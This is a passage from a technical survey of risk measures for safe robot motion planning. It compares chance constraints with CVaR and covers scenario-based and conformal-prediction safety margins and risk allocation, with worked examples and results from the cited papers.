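Both plans meet the chance constraint, and plan B has the lower probability of failure, but a CVaR limit of zero accepts plan A and rejects plan B. The worst 1% of plan A's runs consists of the 0.8% that scrape the wall and another 0.2% that clear it by 20 cm, so their average loss is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 20 = −2.4 cm. For plan B it is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 20 = 28 cm. These averages use the definition of CVaR for discrete losses from *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002).

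Most people would rather scrape a wall twice than drive through it once, which favors CVaR here. Its advocates also object that value-at-risk is neither subadditive nor convex in general, as Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) point out in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*. A risk measure is subadditive if the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks. For a safety limit, convexity means that any blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable.

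Suppose a relief team can divide its supplies between two drones, each of which crashes with probability 4%, independently of the other. The team wants at most a 5% chance of losing more than 30% of the supplies. Sending everything on one drone meets this limit, because the chance of a loss is 4%, but an even split exceeds it, because the chance that at least one drone crashes is 7.84%. The acceptable plans put either at most 30% or at least 70% of the supplies on the first drone, so an optimiser that starts in one range may never find a better plan in the other. Value-at-risk also violates subadditivity in this example, because at the 5% level each half-load has a value-at-risk of zero, but the two together have a value-at-risk of half the supplies.

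CVaR, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, ranks the options differently. It is 80% of the supplies with one drone and 51.6% with an even split, so spreading the load is better by this measure. However, neither one drone nor any split meets a CVaR limit of 30%, so that limit would leave the team with no plan.

CVaR depends on how the designer measures the loss, as already seen with constraints in different units, and this is a more serious objection than its strictness. If each centimetre of overlap counts ten times as much as a centimetre of clearance, plan A's CVaR rises from −2.4 to +12 cm and the plan no longer meets the limit. If the loss is simply 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise, CVaR is at or below zero only when hits never happen, which no planner can guarantee under Gaussian disturbances. Overlap is also a doubtful measure of harm, since a real vehicle does not end up a metre inside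 a wall, and impact speed would reflect the damage more closely.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the loss measures harm. If any violation ends the mission, or a regulator has set a failure probability, value-at-risk expresses the requirement exactly, and CVaR makes the plan more conservative because of differences in severity that may not matter. But when violations range from a scrape to a fatal crash and the designer can put them on a sensible scale, a chance constraint omits the most important information, which is how severe a violation would be.

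For linear constraints with Gaussian errors, switching between value-at-risk and CVaR changes only a constant, κ. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that both measures of a Gaussian loss equal its mean plus κ times its standard deviation. A designer could therefore get the same plans as a CVaR limit at ε = 5% by using a chance constraint at 2.0%, and the same plans as a CVaR limit at 1% by using a chance constraint at 0.38%.

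Limiting the quantile and limiting the CVaR are also equivalent when the planner knows only the mean and variance and wants protection against every such distribution. In the two-point distribution behind Cantelli's inequality, the worst ε of cases all have the same loss, so their average equals the quantile. *Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constraints* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2022) recounts a 2013 result that extends this to several constraints at once. The planner multiplies each constraint by a scaling factor, takes the largest, and limits its worst-case CVaR. With the best factors, this limit matches the distributionally robust chance constraint exactly. Finding those factors is a non-convex problem, so the planner may have to settle for worse ones. The paper also notes that the union bound can perform poorly even with the best possible division of risk.

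### Why a CVaR limit implies the chance constraint

A designer who cares only about the failure probability may still use CVaR, because it is easier to optimise. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) gives two reasons why chance constraints are hard. Checking one may require simulation, which takes more computation when ε is small, and the set of acceptable plans may be non-convex even when the constraint is linear in both the plan and the disturbance. The two difficulties can occur separately. If the coefficients of a linear constraint are uniformly distributed in a box, the acceptable plans form a convex set for ε below one half, but no algorithm can compute the probability accurately in polynomial time unless P = NP.

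Nemirovski and Shapiro therefore look for a *safe convex approximation*: a convex condition that guarantees the chance constraint, possibly at the price of rejecting some acceptable plans. The probability of a violation is the average of a step function that equals 1 when the loss g is positive and 0 otherwise. Replacing the step with a convex function that is never below it gives an upper bound on the probability. For any t > 0, the hinge function max(0, 1 + g/t) qualifies. It is at least 1 when g is positive and never negative, so

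P(g > 0) ≤ E[max(0, g + t)] / t.

If the right-hand side is at most ε for some t, the chance constraint holds. Multiplying by t/ε and setting γ = −t turns this condition into

γ + E[max(0, g − γ)] / ε ≤ 0,

whose left-hand side is the expression that CVaR minimises over γ. Hence CVaR_ε(g) ≤ 0 is a safe approximation, and Nemirovski and Shapiro credit the idea to Rockafellar and Uryasev. It is convex in the plan whenever g is.

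The hinge also gives the tightest bound of any function in this construction. Any convex, non-decreasing function that equals 1 at zero and exceeds 1 afterwards lies above its tangent at zero. If the function is also non-negative, as this construction requires, it lies above some hinge and so cannot give a tighter bound. For some problems, though, a convex condition outside this construction may be tighter than CVaR.

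Looser functions can still be easier to compute. The hinge average is awkward when the loss adds up many independent disturbances, because the planner needs the distribution of the sum. With the exponential function e^(g/t), the average over the sum splits into a product of averages, one per disturbance. The resulting quantity is the *entropic value-at-risk*:

EVaR_ε(g) = the smallest value over t > 0 of t · ( ln E[e^(g/t)] + ln(1/ε) ).

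Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), the upper bound on value-at-risk derived from the Chernoff inequality, is never smaller than CVaR at the same risk level ε. For a Gaussian loss, it equals the mean plus √(2 ln(1/ε)) standard deviations. Nemirovski and Shapiro call the constraint that limits EVaR a Bernstein approximation of the chance constraint.

In the earlier example of ten gusts, the margin depends heavily on the choice of bound. The worst possible shift is 50 cm, and a margin of 27 cm covers 99.9% of runs. At that level, entropic value-at-risk gives a margin of 31.5 cm. Cantelli's inequality gives 2.9 m, nearly six times the worst possible shift, because it uses the variance but not the known range. A planner with a reliable worst-case bound should also compute the margin from that bound and use the smaller of the two.

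Nemirovski and Shapiro also describe a bound that requires only that the disturbances be independent, have mean zero and stay within known ranges. The margin is √(2 ln(1/ε)) times the square root of the sum of the squares of the disturbances' maximum magnitudes. At ε = 0.1%, the margin for the ten gusts is 59 cm, which is no help because their worst case is 50 cm. For a hundred such gusts, it is 1.9 m against a worst case of 5 m, because the chance that they all push the same way becomes negligible.

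### CVaR along a whole path

To limit the CVaR of the largest violation along the path, Lew and colleagues draw M random scenarios, each with its own disturbances and obstacles, and look for a single plan, a threshold γ and numbers y_1, …, y_M that satisfy

- y_i ≥ 0 for every scenario i,
- y_i ≥ g_jk − γ for every constraint j and step k in scenario i,
- εMγ + y_1 + … + y_M ≤ 0.

The second condition requires y_i to be at least as large as the worst overshoot anywhere on the path, and the third keeps the sample CVaR at or below zero. A direct sample version of the chance constraint would count the failed scenarios, and that count jumps as the plan changes. The three conditions vary smoothly if the constraints do, so a standard gradient-based solver can handle them. The planner estimates its margin from a finite sample, which adds sampling error.

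Lew and colleagues tested the method on a drone with an uncertain payload among uncertain obstacles, and on a car near a pedestrian of unknown temperament. They compared it with a planner that approximates the state as Gaussian, applies the union bound and optimises how it divides the risk. The table shows median results over 30 plans, each checked on 10,000 fresh samples. Cost measures control effort.

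| Task | Allowed risk | CVaR planner: violations | Cost | Gaussian planner: violations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 5% | 2.1% | 76.6 | 1.3% | 69.9 |
| Drone | 10% | 5.6% | 54.0 | 2.3% | 61.8 |
| Drone | 30% | 11.7% | 46.0 | 6.0% | 50.7 |
| Car | 1% | 0.2% | 56.3 | 0.0% | 60.2 |
| Car | 5% | 0.8% | 53.5 | 0.3% | 55.0 |
| Car | 10% | 3.1% | 50.9 | 1.2% | 52.5 |

A planner that ignored uncertainty violated the constraints in 73.8% of drone runs and 53.1% of car runs. The CVaR planner stayed within every limit but used only about a sixth to just over half of the allowed risk, so a designer who wanted to use the full allowance would have to raise ε and test again. Lew and colleagues call the Gaussian planner overly conservative, which fits most of the results, but for the drone at 5% it was safer than the CVaR planner and also achieved a lower objective value. The two planners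 differ in their uncertainty model and treatment of time as well as their risk measure, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from CVaR.

The convexity of CVaR helps less in motion planning than in finance. CVaR preserves convexity only if the loss is convex, and clearance from an obstacle is not, because a vehicle can pass on the left or the right but the average of the two paths goes through the obstacle. *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control Using CVaR-Constrained Optimization* (2019) names convexity as an advantage of CVaR over chance constraints, yet its controller for a quadrotor among moving obstacles still has to solve a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. The method first finds a reference path with RRT*, a random tree search, and then limits the CVaR as the quadrotor follows it.

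A CVaR estimate can depend heavily on the sample. The robot arm of Enwerem and colleagues has to fit an object into a slot with 8.75 mm of clearance on each side, and the initial estimate of the slot's position has a standard deviation of 12 mm. At every step the controller scores 64 candidate command sequences against 16 sampled slot positions and penalises any sequence whose estimated CVaR is above zero. At ε = 5%, the worst 5% of 16 samples rounds up to one sample, so the CVaR estimate is the largest of the 16 losses, with no averaging over the tail.

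In simulation, the arm succeeded in 82% of trials at ε = 5%, 73% at 10% and 55% at 50%. It made unwanted contact in 27% of trials at ε = 50% and in none at the other two settings. Each setting had 11 trials, so the gap between 82% and 55% is three trials, which chance could easily produce. At the two stricter settings, the smallest recorded safety margin was still −23.4 mm, although the controller's CVaR estimates were below zero.

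A baseline that Enwerem and colleagues describe as chance-constrained succeeded in 50% of trials. It checks the safety margin only at the average slot position, so it ignores the spread that a chance constraint is meant to cover. They acknowledge that they compared whole controllers and did not isolate the effect of CVaR. Speed is another obstacle to using the method on a real arm, because each decision took about 1.2 seconds on a single processor core, 24 times the 50 milliseconds available.

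## Setting safety margins from data

Every multiplier κ in the earlier table requires at least a known variance. Sometimes a designer has only data, such as wind gust measurements or a neural network's past errors in forecasting pedestrian positions. Two methods can set a margin from such data without assuming the shape of the distribution. The *scenario approach* looks for a plan that works for the sampled disturbances, and *split conformal prediction* uses a quantile of past prediction errors as the margin. Both need more data as the allowed risk gets smaller.

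### The scenario approach

A scenario is one sample of everything random in a run, such as the gusts at all N steps. The method works as follows:

1. Draw m independent scenarios from records or a simulator.
2. Find the cheapest plan that satisfies the constraints in every scenario.
3. If that plan is too cautious, discard r scenarios and find the cheapest plan for the rest.
4. Bound V, the probability that the plan violates a constraint in a new scenario.

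For a convex problem with d decision variables, the bound is

E[V] ≤ (r + d) / (m + 1)

where the average runs over all the samples the designer might have drawn.

*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) derives this bound by adding the new scenario to the m in the sample. If the new scenario is neither discarded nor one of those that determine the plan, deleting it leaves the plan unchanged, so the plan computed without it already satisfies it. A violation is therefore possible only if the new scenario is among the r discarded ones or those that determine the plan. In a convex problem with a unique solution, at most d scenarios determine the plan, much as two lines fix a point in a plane. The bound follows because the new scenario is equally likely to be any of the m + 1. The argument can fail for an arbitrary discarding rule, because deleting one scenario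 might change which others the rule discards.

A plan with one command at each of 20 steps has d = 20. If the designer allows a 1% risk and discards no scenarios, the bound requires 20/(m + 1) ≤ 0.01, which takes at least 1,999 scenarios. With 4,999 scenarios, the designer could discard 30 and keep the same bound. Each scenario covers all the steps, so if the plan covers the whole mission, the bound applies directly to the mission risk and the designer doesn't need the union bound.

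This bound is only an average, though, and the designer has just one sample. For a convex problem with r = 0, the chance of drawing a sample that leads to a plan with a risk above ε is at most

Σ C(m, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(m − i), summed over i = 0, …, d − 1,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios from m. With 1,999 scenarios and d = 20, this comes to 47%, so the plan could have nearly an even chance of exceeding the 1% limit. About 3,200 scenarios bring that chance down to 1%. Simpler formulas demand more data. The one that Sharma and Sivaranjani (2023) use in *Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* asks for about 19,400 scenarios in the same case.

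Feedback quickly raises the number of decision variables. In *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies*, Chen and Doerschel (2026) let each command depend linearly on all earlier disturbances. With one command and one disturbance per step, a 20-step plan has 190 feedback gains and 20 basic commands. The average bound would require 20,999 scenarios at a 1% risk.

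Sharma and Sivaranjani keep d, the number of decision variables, small by choosing only the next command. They set three acceleration components for their quadcopter, so 299 scenarios would satisfy the average bound at 1%. But that 1% applies to each step, not to the whole flight. They also had to find a special formulation to make obstacle avoidance convex.

### Split conformal prediction

A planner that shares space with people usually relies on a learned predictor of their movements. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, compute the margin for one future step like this:

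1. Train the predictor on one set of recorded trajectories.
2. Run it on m other trajectories, the *calibration set*, and record the distance between the predicted and true positions in each.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one with rank p = (m + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call this error C.
4. Keep the planned path at least C farther from the predicted position than the safety rule requires.

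When a new error is ranked among the m old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places, so it exceeds the margin C with probability at most ε. If the error is at most C, the pedestrian is within C of the predicted position and the vehicle keeps the required distance. With 1,000 old errors and ε = 1%, C is the 991st smallest error, one rank above the sample's value-at-risk.

If the rank p is larger than m, the data give no finite margin. To avoid this, the designer needs (m + 1)(1 − ε) ≤ m, or m ≥ 1/ε − 1. A step risk of 0.0001 therefore requires at least 9,999 calibration runs, and with exactly that many the margin is the largest error in the data. The guarantee again holds on average over calibration sets, and about 37% of sets of this size would give a margin with a true step risk above 0.0001. The next table shows how many runs the designer needs when a 1% mission limit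 is divided equally among the steps.

| Steps N | Risk per step | Runs for a finite margin | Runs for 99% confidence at one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99 | 459 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 999 | 4,603 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 9,999 | 46,050 |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 99,999 | 460,515 |

Lindemann and colleagues had too little data in a driving simulator test. Their car took 60 planning steps to cross an intersection with four pedestrians. They limited the mission risk to 5% and had 1,500 calibration runs. Dividing the limit by 60 would have made each margin the largest error in the calibration data. They divided it by 30, which gives the second largest error, so the union bound limits the risk to 5% over only half the crossing, or to 10% over all of it. They also weakened the formal guarantee by using the smallest margin found at any time for each prediction horizon, and by letting the planner relax the constraints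 when it had no other solution. In 100 test runs, the car violated the safety distance once.

### Scoring whole trajectories

The division by N is avoidable. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, give each calibration run a single score,

R = max(α_1 R_1, …, α_N R_N)

where R_k is the prediction error at step k and α_k is a weight. They apply the conformal rule once, at the full mission risk Δ, and get a threshold C. The margin at step k is C/α_k, and all the errors stay within their margins together with probability at least 1 − Δ. At Δ = 1%, this needs only 99 calibration runs for a finite margin, however long the horizon.

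The weights matter because prediction errors usually grow with time. If the weights were equal, a large error at the last step would also set the margin at the first step. Cleaveland and colleagues choose non-negative weights that sum to one and minimize the 1 − Δ quantile of the score. They do this on separate trajectories, because weights tuned to the calibration runs would make those runs score lower than new ones.

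In a pedestrian simulation with 20 prediction steps and a 95% target, the margins held along the whole trajectory in 95.6% of cases, compared with 99.5% when the risk was split equally among the steps. For the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter, the figures were 95.3% and 99.3%. The margins shrank more for pedestrians, whose prediction errors had longer tails. Choosing the weights leaves less data for calibration. In the F-16 test, moving more of the 1,000 trajectories from calibration to weight selection made the margins slightly smaller but the achieved safety level more variable.

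### How the two methods connect

Finding a conformal margin is a scenario problem with one decision variable. Calafiore, building on earlier work by O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, writes it as finding the smallest q that is at least as large as all but r of the m errors. The solution is the (r + 1)th largest error, and the discarded scenarios are the r errors above it. With d = 1, the scenario bound gives an average risk of (r + 1)/(m + 1), which is exact for continuous errors. The probability that the true risk exceeds ε is also exact:

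β = Σ C(m, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(m − i), summed over i = 0, …, r.

Calafiore presents the connection as an explanation of the already known average bound for discarded scenarios. The paper's rule for combining margins from several steps is more useful in practice. Suppose the margin at step k has a risk of at most ε_k with confidence 1 − β_k. Then the risk of exceeding at least one margin is at most ε_1 + … + ε_N, with confidence at least 1 − (β_1 + … + β_N). This follows from applying the union bound twice, first to the violations and then to the chance of an unlucky calibration set. If errors at different steps are independent, products can replace the sums, but the improvement is small.

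Calafiore tests the rule on a system whose output y follows

y_next = 0.78y + 0.35u + 0.12yu + noise

with input u and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.08. The predictor is a linear model without the yu term. The margins for four steps ahead form a *tube* around the predicted output. Each tube comes from 120 calibration tasks, and Calafiore repeats the calibration 1,000 times for each of three ways to divide a total risk of 22%.

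The planner then starts from y = 0.1 and chooses the largest constant input between 0 and 1 that keeps the predicted output plus its margin at or below 0.7. For each calibration set, Calafiore runs the true system 4,000 times with fresh noise.

| Risk at steps 1 to 4 | Confidence in the 22% limit | Mean risk of leaving the tube | Mean input | Mean probability of exceeding 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
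| 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% | 92.6% | 6.2% | 0.349 | 1.74% |
| 5.5% each | 91.0% | 6.1% | 0.333 | 1.23% |
| 7%, 6%, 5%, 4% | 92.6% | 6.3% | 0.237 | 0.25% |

The total allowed risk is the same in each row, but the first allocation permits an input almost 50% larger than the last, and the output breaks the limit seven times as often. The predicted output rises towards 0.7, so the margin at the fourth step largely determines the input, and allowing more risk there reduces that margin. A planner with a known disturbance model can optimise the allocation as part of the plan.

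The 22% figure is far above the mean risk of leaving the tube because 120 tasks are few for a statement with over 90% confidence. The average risks at the four steps add up to only 10/121, or 8.3%, and the mean risk is lower still because some of the violations overlap. A tube based on the largest error over the four steps was slightly tighter but had the same width at every step.

The certificate does not strictly apply to the planning test, because the calibration tasks used random inputs, while the planner chose its input using the margins. If a designer tried all three allocations and kept the fastest, the confidence would also be lower than stated, because the choice would then depend on the calibration errors.

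### Padding a simulated violation count

When the constraints are not convex but a simulator is available, a planner can simply count violations. Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *CC-VPSTO*, simulate each candidate path against m sampled futures and accept it if it collides in at most k of them. The obvious threshold is k = εm, but a path whose true risk is just above ε would pass that test about half the time. They therefore *pad* the constraint by choosing the largest k for which

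Σ C(m, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(m − i), summed over i = 0, …, k,

is at most β, the accepted chance of passing an unsafe path. For ε = 5% and β = 5%, a planner with 100 samples can accept one collision instead of five, and a planner with 1,000 samples can accept 38 instead of 50. At ε = 1%, 100 samples are too few even if none of them collides, and the smallest usable number is 299.

The calculation assumes that the path does not depend on the samples. An optimiser breaks this assumption because it searches for a path that does well on those particular samples, so Brudermüller and colleagues call the method a heuristic in general. The designer can address this by testing the finished path on fresh samples. If the planner keeps trying until a path passes, the chance of accepting an unsafe path grows with each attempt, and the designer has to correct for that.

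In simulations with one obstacle whose position followed a Gaussian distribution, about 95% of the paths stayed within the risk limit, as intended. With a three-peaked distribution, raising the limit from 5% to 20% shortened the average movement by about 40%. Among moving obstacles, the planner replanned four times a second with 100 samples each time and had no collisions at limits of up to 5% per plan. A planner that avoided only the average predicted obstacle paths collided in about half the runs in the hardest setting. Brudermüller and colleagues designed the method for tasks where a violation is undesirable but not catastrophic, which suits the modest risk levels that 100 samples can support.

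### Covering all distributions near the sample

An ambiguity set can also be centred on a finite sample. Chen and Doerschel require their constraints to hold for every distribution within a given *Wasserstein distance* of the sample. In its simplest form, this is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The set's radius ρ and the number of samples determine how likely it is to contain the true distribution. Because the exact constraint is hard to solve, Chen and Doerschel limit the worst-case CVaR instead.

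To protect the vehicle beside the wall in this way, the planner has to add ρ/ε to the margin. Moving the worst ε fraction of errors towards the wall by ρ/ε moves the distribution by only ρ on average, so the shifted distribution is still in the set, and its CVaR is higher by ρ/ε. With ρ = 1 mm, the extra margin is 10 cm at ε = 1% and 1 m at ε = 0.1%.

A known bound on the disturbance caps this growth. Chen and Doerschel assume such a bound, so their planner approaches a worst-case planner at very small ε. To make it less conservative, they optimise the feedback gains along with the plan. In their simulations, this produced valid plans from a larger set of starting states than a fixed gain did.

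### When the planner changes the data

Conformal guarantees require *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the calibration runs and the new run does not change their joint distribution. Independent runs from one distribution are exchangeable. Successive steps of one run generally are not, because each position depends on the last, so the methods above treat a whole run as one sample. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) treats a whole planning problem as the sample. Its guarantee therefore holds on average over new problems of the same kind, and the risk may be higher on a particular difficult problem.

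Data from one environment may not represent another. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a robust form of conformal prediction for planning when the two differ. The planner can also cause the difference. A vehicle with a wider margin drives differently, and pedestrians may respond by walking differently, which would make the calibration data out of date. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the vehicle's actions do not affect how pedestrians move.

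A margin calibrated on earlier data can be too large or too small. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, simulated vehicles that react to one another and calibrated the margin once, on data from before the vehicle used it. With two vehicles and a target miss rate of 15%, the true position fell outside the predicted region only 0.3% of the time, and the vehicle was so cautious that it sometimes got stuck. With three vehicles and a target of 10%, the position fell outside the region 40.4% of the time, although only 2.3% of runs ended in a collision.

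Binny and Dixit then recalibrated repeatedly, each time on 250 trajectories collected with the latest margin. This brought the three-vehicle figure down to 11.0%, or to 7.1% when they also retrained the predictor. The margins are certain to settle if a small change in one causes an even smaller change in the next. Without retraining, the three-vehicle margins began to change again when the process ran longer. Margins used before they settle have no guarantee.

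Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, address the risk during this transition. They start from a margin wide enough to be safe and update it with the rule

new margin ≥ calibrated error under the old plan + b × (largest change in the commands)

where b limits how far the other agents' positions can shift for each unit of change in the vehicle's commands. The new plan depends on the new margin and the margin depends on the plan, so the method searches for the smallest margin that satisfies the rule.

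They tested this in simulation with a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, using a predictor that ignores the pedestrian's reaction. The target was for 90% of the pedestrian's paths to stay inside the predicted region. With a single calibration, almost none did. With recalibration but no extra term, the share also fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered later. With the extra term, the method met the target throughout, and its margin settled at about 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the single calibration.

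In a second test with quadcopters, the margin shrank from 8 m to about 1 m. None of the methods had a collision, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The proof of safety depends on b, which is easy to obtain for a simulated pedestrian with a known equation of motion but not for a real one. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow b to be estimated from data instead, but the guarantee then holds only if the estimate is large enough. Online adaptive methods don't need b because they adjust the margin during operation, but their guarantees typically cover only the long-run average.

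## Dividing the mission's risk among the planned steps

Under the union bound, a plan meets a mission limit Δ if its step risks ε_1, …, ε_N add up to at most Δ. The bound does not fix the individual step risks, and choosing them is called *risk allocation*. A good allocation gives a plan with a lower objective value for the same Δ. In the earlier example with calibrated tubes, allowing more risk at the last of four steps permitted a much larger input.

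Suppose the plan covers the whole mission and every constraint is linear. Let ε_jk be the risk allowed for constraint j at step k, σ_jk the standard deviation of the state in the direction that the constraint restricts, and κ(ε) the multiplier from the earlier table. The planner looks for the commands and risks ε_jk ≥ 0 that minimise the cost of the plan, subject to

- h_jᵀx̄_k + κ(ε_jk) · σ_jk ≤ b_j for every constraint j and step k,
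- the sum of all ε_jk ≤ Δ.

### Equal shares and the price of a margin

The simplest method gives every constraint at every step the same share of Δ and optimises only the commands. The share depends on how the designer counts constraints. A vehicle is clear of a four-sided obstacle if it is beyond any one side, so only one of the four constraints has to hold at each step. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour (2021), in *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees*, therefore let the planner pick one side per obstacle and step, and give the other sides no risk. With three four-sided obstacles, 20 steps and Δ = 1%, counting one side instead of four raises each share from 0.0042% to 0.017% and lowers the Gaussian multiplier from 3.93 to 3.59.

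Dividing the risk equally among the steps still wastes some of it on steps where a narrower margin brings no benefit. Ono and colleagues illustrate this with a racing car that must reach the goal as fast as possible, with less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Driving closer to the wall shortens the path at a corner but saves no time on a straight, so a good driver keeps a wide margin on the straights and takes most of the risk at the corner.

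The same reasoning gives a condition for the best division. Let p_k be the price of margin at step k, meaning the cost saved per metre of margin removed. If the error is Gaussian, a small increase dε in the risk at step k lowers the multiplier by dε/φ(κ_k), which saves p_k · σ_k · dε/φ(κ_k). Whenever this saving is larger at one step than at another, moving risk to the step with the larger saving makes the plan cheaper. At the best division,

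p_k · σ_k / φ(κ_k)

therefore has the same value at every step where the margin affects the cost.

How much a planner gains from this depends on the tail bound. The table gives the margins, in standard deviations, for a plan with one step at a corner and one on a straight, with Δ = 0.1%.

| Risk at corner / straight | Gaussian margins | Cantelli margins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% / 0.05% | 3.29 / 3.29 | 44.7 / 44.7 |
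| 0.09% / 0.01% | 3.12 / 3.72 | 33.3 / 100 |

With σ = 0.1 m, the Gaussian planner gains 1.7 cm at the corner and loses 4.3 cm on the straight. The Cantelli planner gains 1.1 m and loses 5.5 m. The move is worthwhile if a metre at the corner is worth more than 2.5 times as much as a metre on the straight for the Gaussian planner, or more than 4.9 times as much for the Cantelli planner.

If margin at the corner is weighted 7.7 times as heavily, the best Gaussian division is 0.09%/0.01%, but it lowers the weighted total of the margins by only 3%. With the same weights, the best Cantelli division is about 0.08%/0.02%, and it lowers the total by 12%. Allocation therefore matters more when the margin depends strongly on ε, but a badly chosen division also raises the total more.

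The number of steps also affects how much the planner can gain by dividing risk unevenly. With two steps, the corner would still need a Gaussian margin of 3.09 standard deviations even if it received the entire 0.1%. In a 100-step plan with Δ = 1%, equal shares require a margin of 3.72 standard deviations at every step. If only one step is tight, the planner can reduce that step's margin to nearly 2.33 by giving it almost all the risk.

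### Iterative risk allocation

Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams proposed a simple way to find a better division in 2008, called *iterative risk allocation*. It alternates between planning with fixed risks and adjusting the risks. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, write the algorithm as follows:

1. Give every constraint at every step an equal share of Δ.
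2. Find the cheapest plan for these fixed risks, and compute the risk r_jk that the plan takes at each constraint.
3. Call a constraint *active* if the plan uses its full allowance, so that r_jk = ε_jk, and *inactive* otherwise. Stop if all constraints are active or all are inactive.
4. Lower the allowance of each inactive constraint to ρε_jk + (1 − ρ)r_jk, where ρ is between 0 and 1.
5. Divide the freed risk equally among the active constraints.
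6. Return to step 2, and stop once the cost hardly changes.

Suppose Δ = 1% and the plan has ten steps with one constraint each, so every step starts with 0.1%. The first plan uses the full 0.1% at each of two steps in a corner but only 0.01% at each of the other eight. With ρ = 0.7, each of those eight allowances drops to 0.073%, which frees 0.216% in total. Each corner step then gets 0.208%, and its Gaussian margin shrinks from 3.09 to 2.87 standard deviations.

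The cost cannot rise from one round to the next if the planner solves each fixed-risk problem exactly. Step 4 keeps every inactive allowance above the current plan's risk at that step, so the plan remains feasible. It also still has the lowest cost, because tightening constraints only removes alternatives. Step 5 loosens the active constraints, which keeps the plan feasible and may allow one with a lower cost.

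However, step 2 needs a plan to start from, and equal shares may not allow one even when another division does. Suppose a vehicle with σ = 0.1 m drives between two walls for 20 steps, with Δ = 1%. At one step the walls form a gap that leaves 0.6 m of free play. Equal shares give each of the 40 constraints 0.025%, so the two margins at the gap need 0.70 m and no plan exists. If the planner instead allows 0.14% for each wall at the gap, the margins just fit, and 0.72% remains for the other 38 constraints.

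*Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (Dai, Schaffert and colleagues, 2018) presents a variant for this situation. The planner first finds a path that avoids collisions when there is no noise, then estimates the collision risk at each waypoint. It moves unused risk allowance from the inactive waypoints to those whose estimated risk exceeds their allowance, penalises the arm positions that caused the excess, and plans again. The cycle ends when the estimated risk at every waypoint is within its allowance or the planner reaches its iteration limit. The method can therefore start without an acceptable plan, but it is not guaranteed to find one. *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (Dai, Hofmann and Williams, 2019) describes a later version of the system that adds the 2008 algorithm to improve an acceptable plan while the robot carries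 it out.

The planner also has to decide on which side to pass each obstacle. Ono and colleagues search over these choices with *branch and bound*, which splits the options into groups and discards a group once a lower bound on its cost exceeds the cost of a known plan. When a side has been chosen for every obstacle, the planner solves a convex problem that includes the division of risk. For most groups with some sides still undecided, it computes the bound from a linear approximation, which is faster to solve.

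### Choosing the risks and the feedback together

Iteration is not always necessary. When the designer has already fixed the feedback, each σ_jk is a known number, and the Gaussian multiplier κ(ε) is convex for ε up to one half, so Ono and colleagues can optimise the commands and the risks in a single convex problem. This is harder in practice because κ has no elementary formula, and fast solvers for *conic* problems, a broad class of convex problems, accept only certain functions.

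Optimising the feedback as well is harder, because stronger feedback reduces σ and the margin κ(ε) · σ becomes a product of two unknowns, which is not convex. Suppose one plan has a risk of 4%, σ = 5 cm and exactly the 8.8 cm of clearance it requires, and another has a risk of 6%, σ = 15 cm and exactly the 23.3 cm it requires. The plan halfway between them has a risk of 5%, σ = 10 cm and a clearance of 16.0 cm, but it requires 16.4 cm, so it violates the constraint even though the other two plans satisfy it.

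Pilipovsky and Tsiotras deal with this by alternating between optimising the feedback for fixed risks and adjusting the risks. They cite the 2008 result that finding the best division is a convex problem. Barbosa and Löfberg object that this does not guarantee convergence even to a local optimum. They are right when the feedback can change, because the product of the risk and feedback terms makes the combined problem non-convex. The cost still never rises, but the iterations may settle on a division that is not the best.

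Barbosa and Löfberg instead prepare a list of feedback laws in advance and let the planner choose one law for the whole horizon each time it plans. A variable δ_i equals 1 for the chosen law and 0 for all others. If law i gives a standard deviation of r_i, and c is the clearance of the average path, the constraint is

κ(ε) · (δ_1 r_1 + δ_2 r_2 + …) ≤ c.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Because exactly one δ_i equals 1, the logarithm of the bracket equals δ_1 log r_1 + δ_2 log r_2 + …, which is linear in the choice. The constraint becomes

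log κ(ε) + δ_1 log r_1 + δ_2 log r_2 + … ≤ log c.

This form is convex for ε up to 15.8%, apart from the requirement that each δ_i be 0 or 1. Barbosa and Löfberg also derive a form that uses 1/κ, valid for ε up to 7.8%, and one that uses √κ, valid up to 23.9%. In each form, they replace the function of κ with a slightly conservative approximation that conic solvers accept. Branch and bound then finds the best feedback law without trying all of them.

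The test used a simulated vehicle, a ten-step horizon, 125 candidate feedback laws and a 15% limit on the total risk of leaving the permitted region or entering an obstacle. The comparison method solves a separate problem for each feedback law. The table shows the average solution time per planning step, in seconds.

| | 1/κ form | √κ form | log κ form | Every law separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
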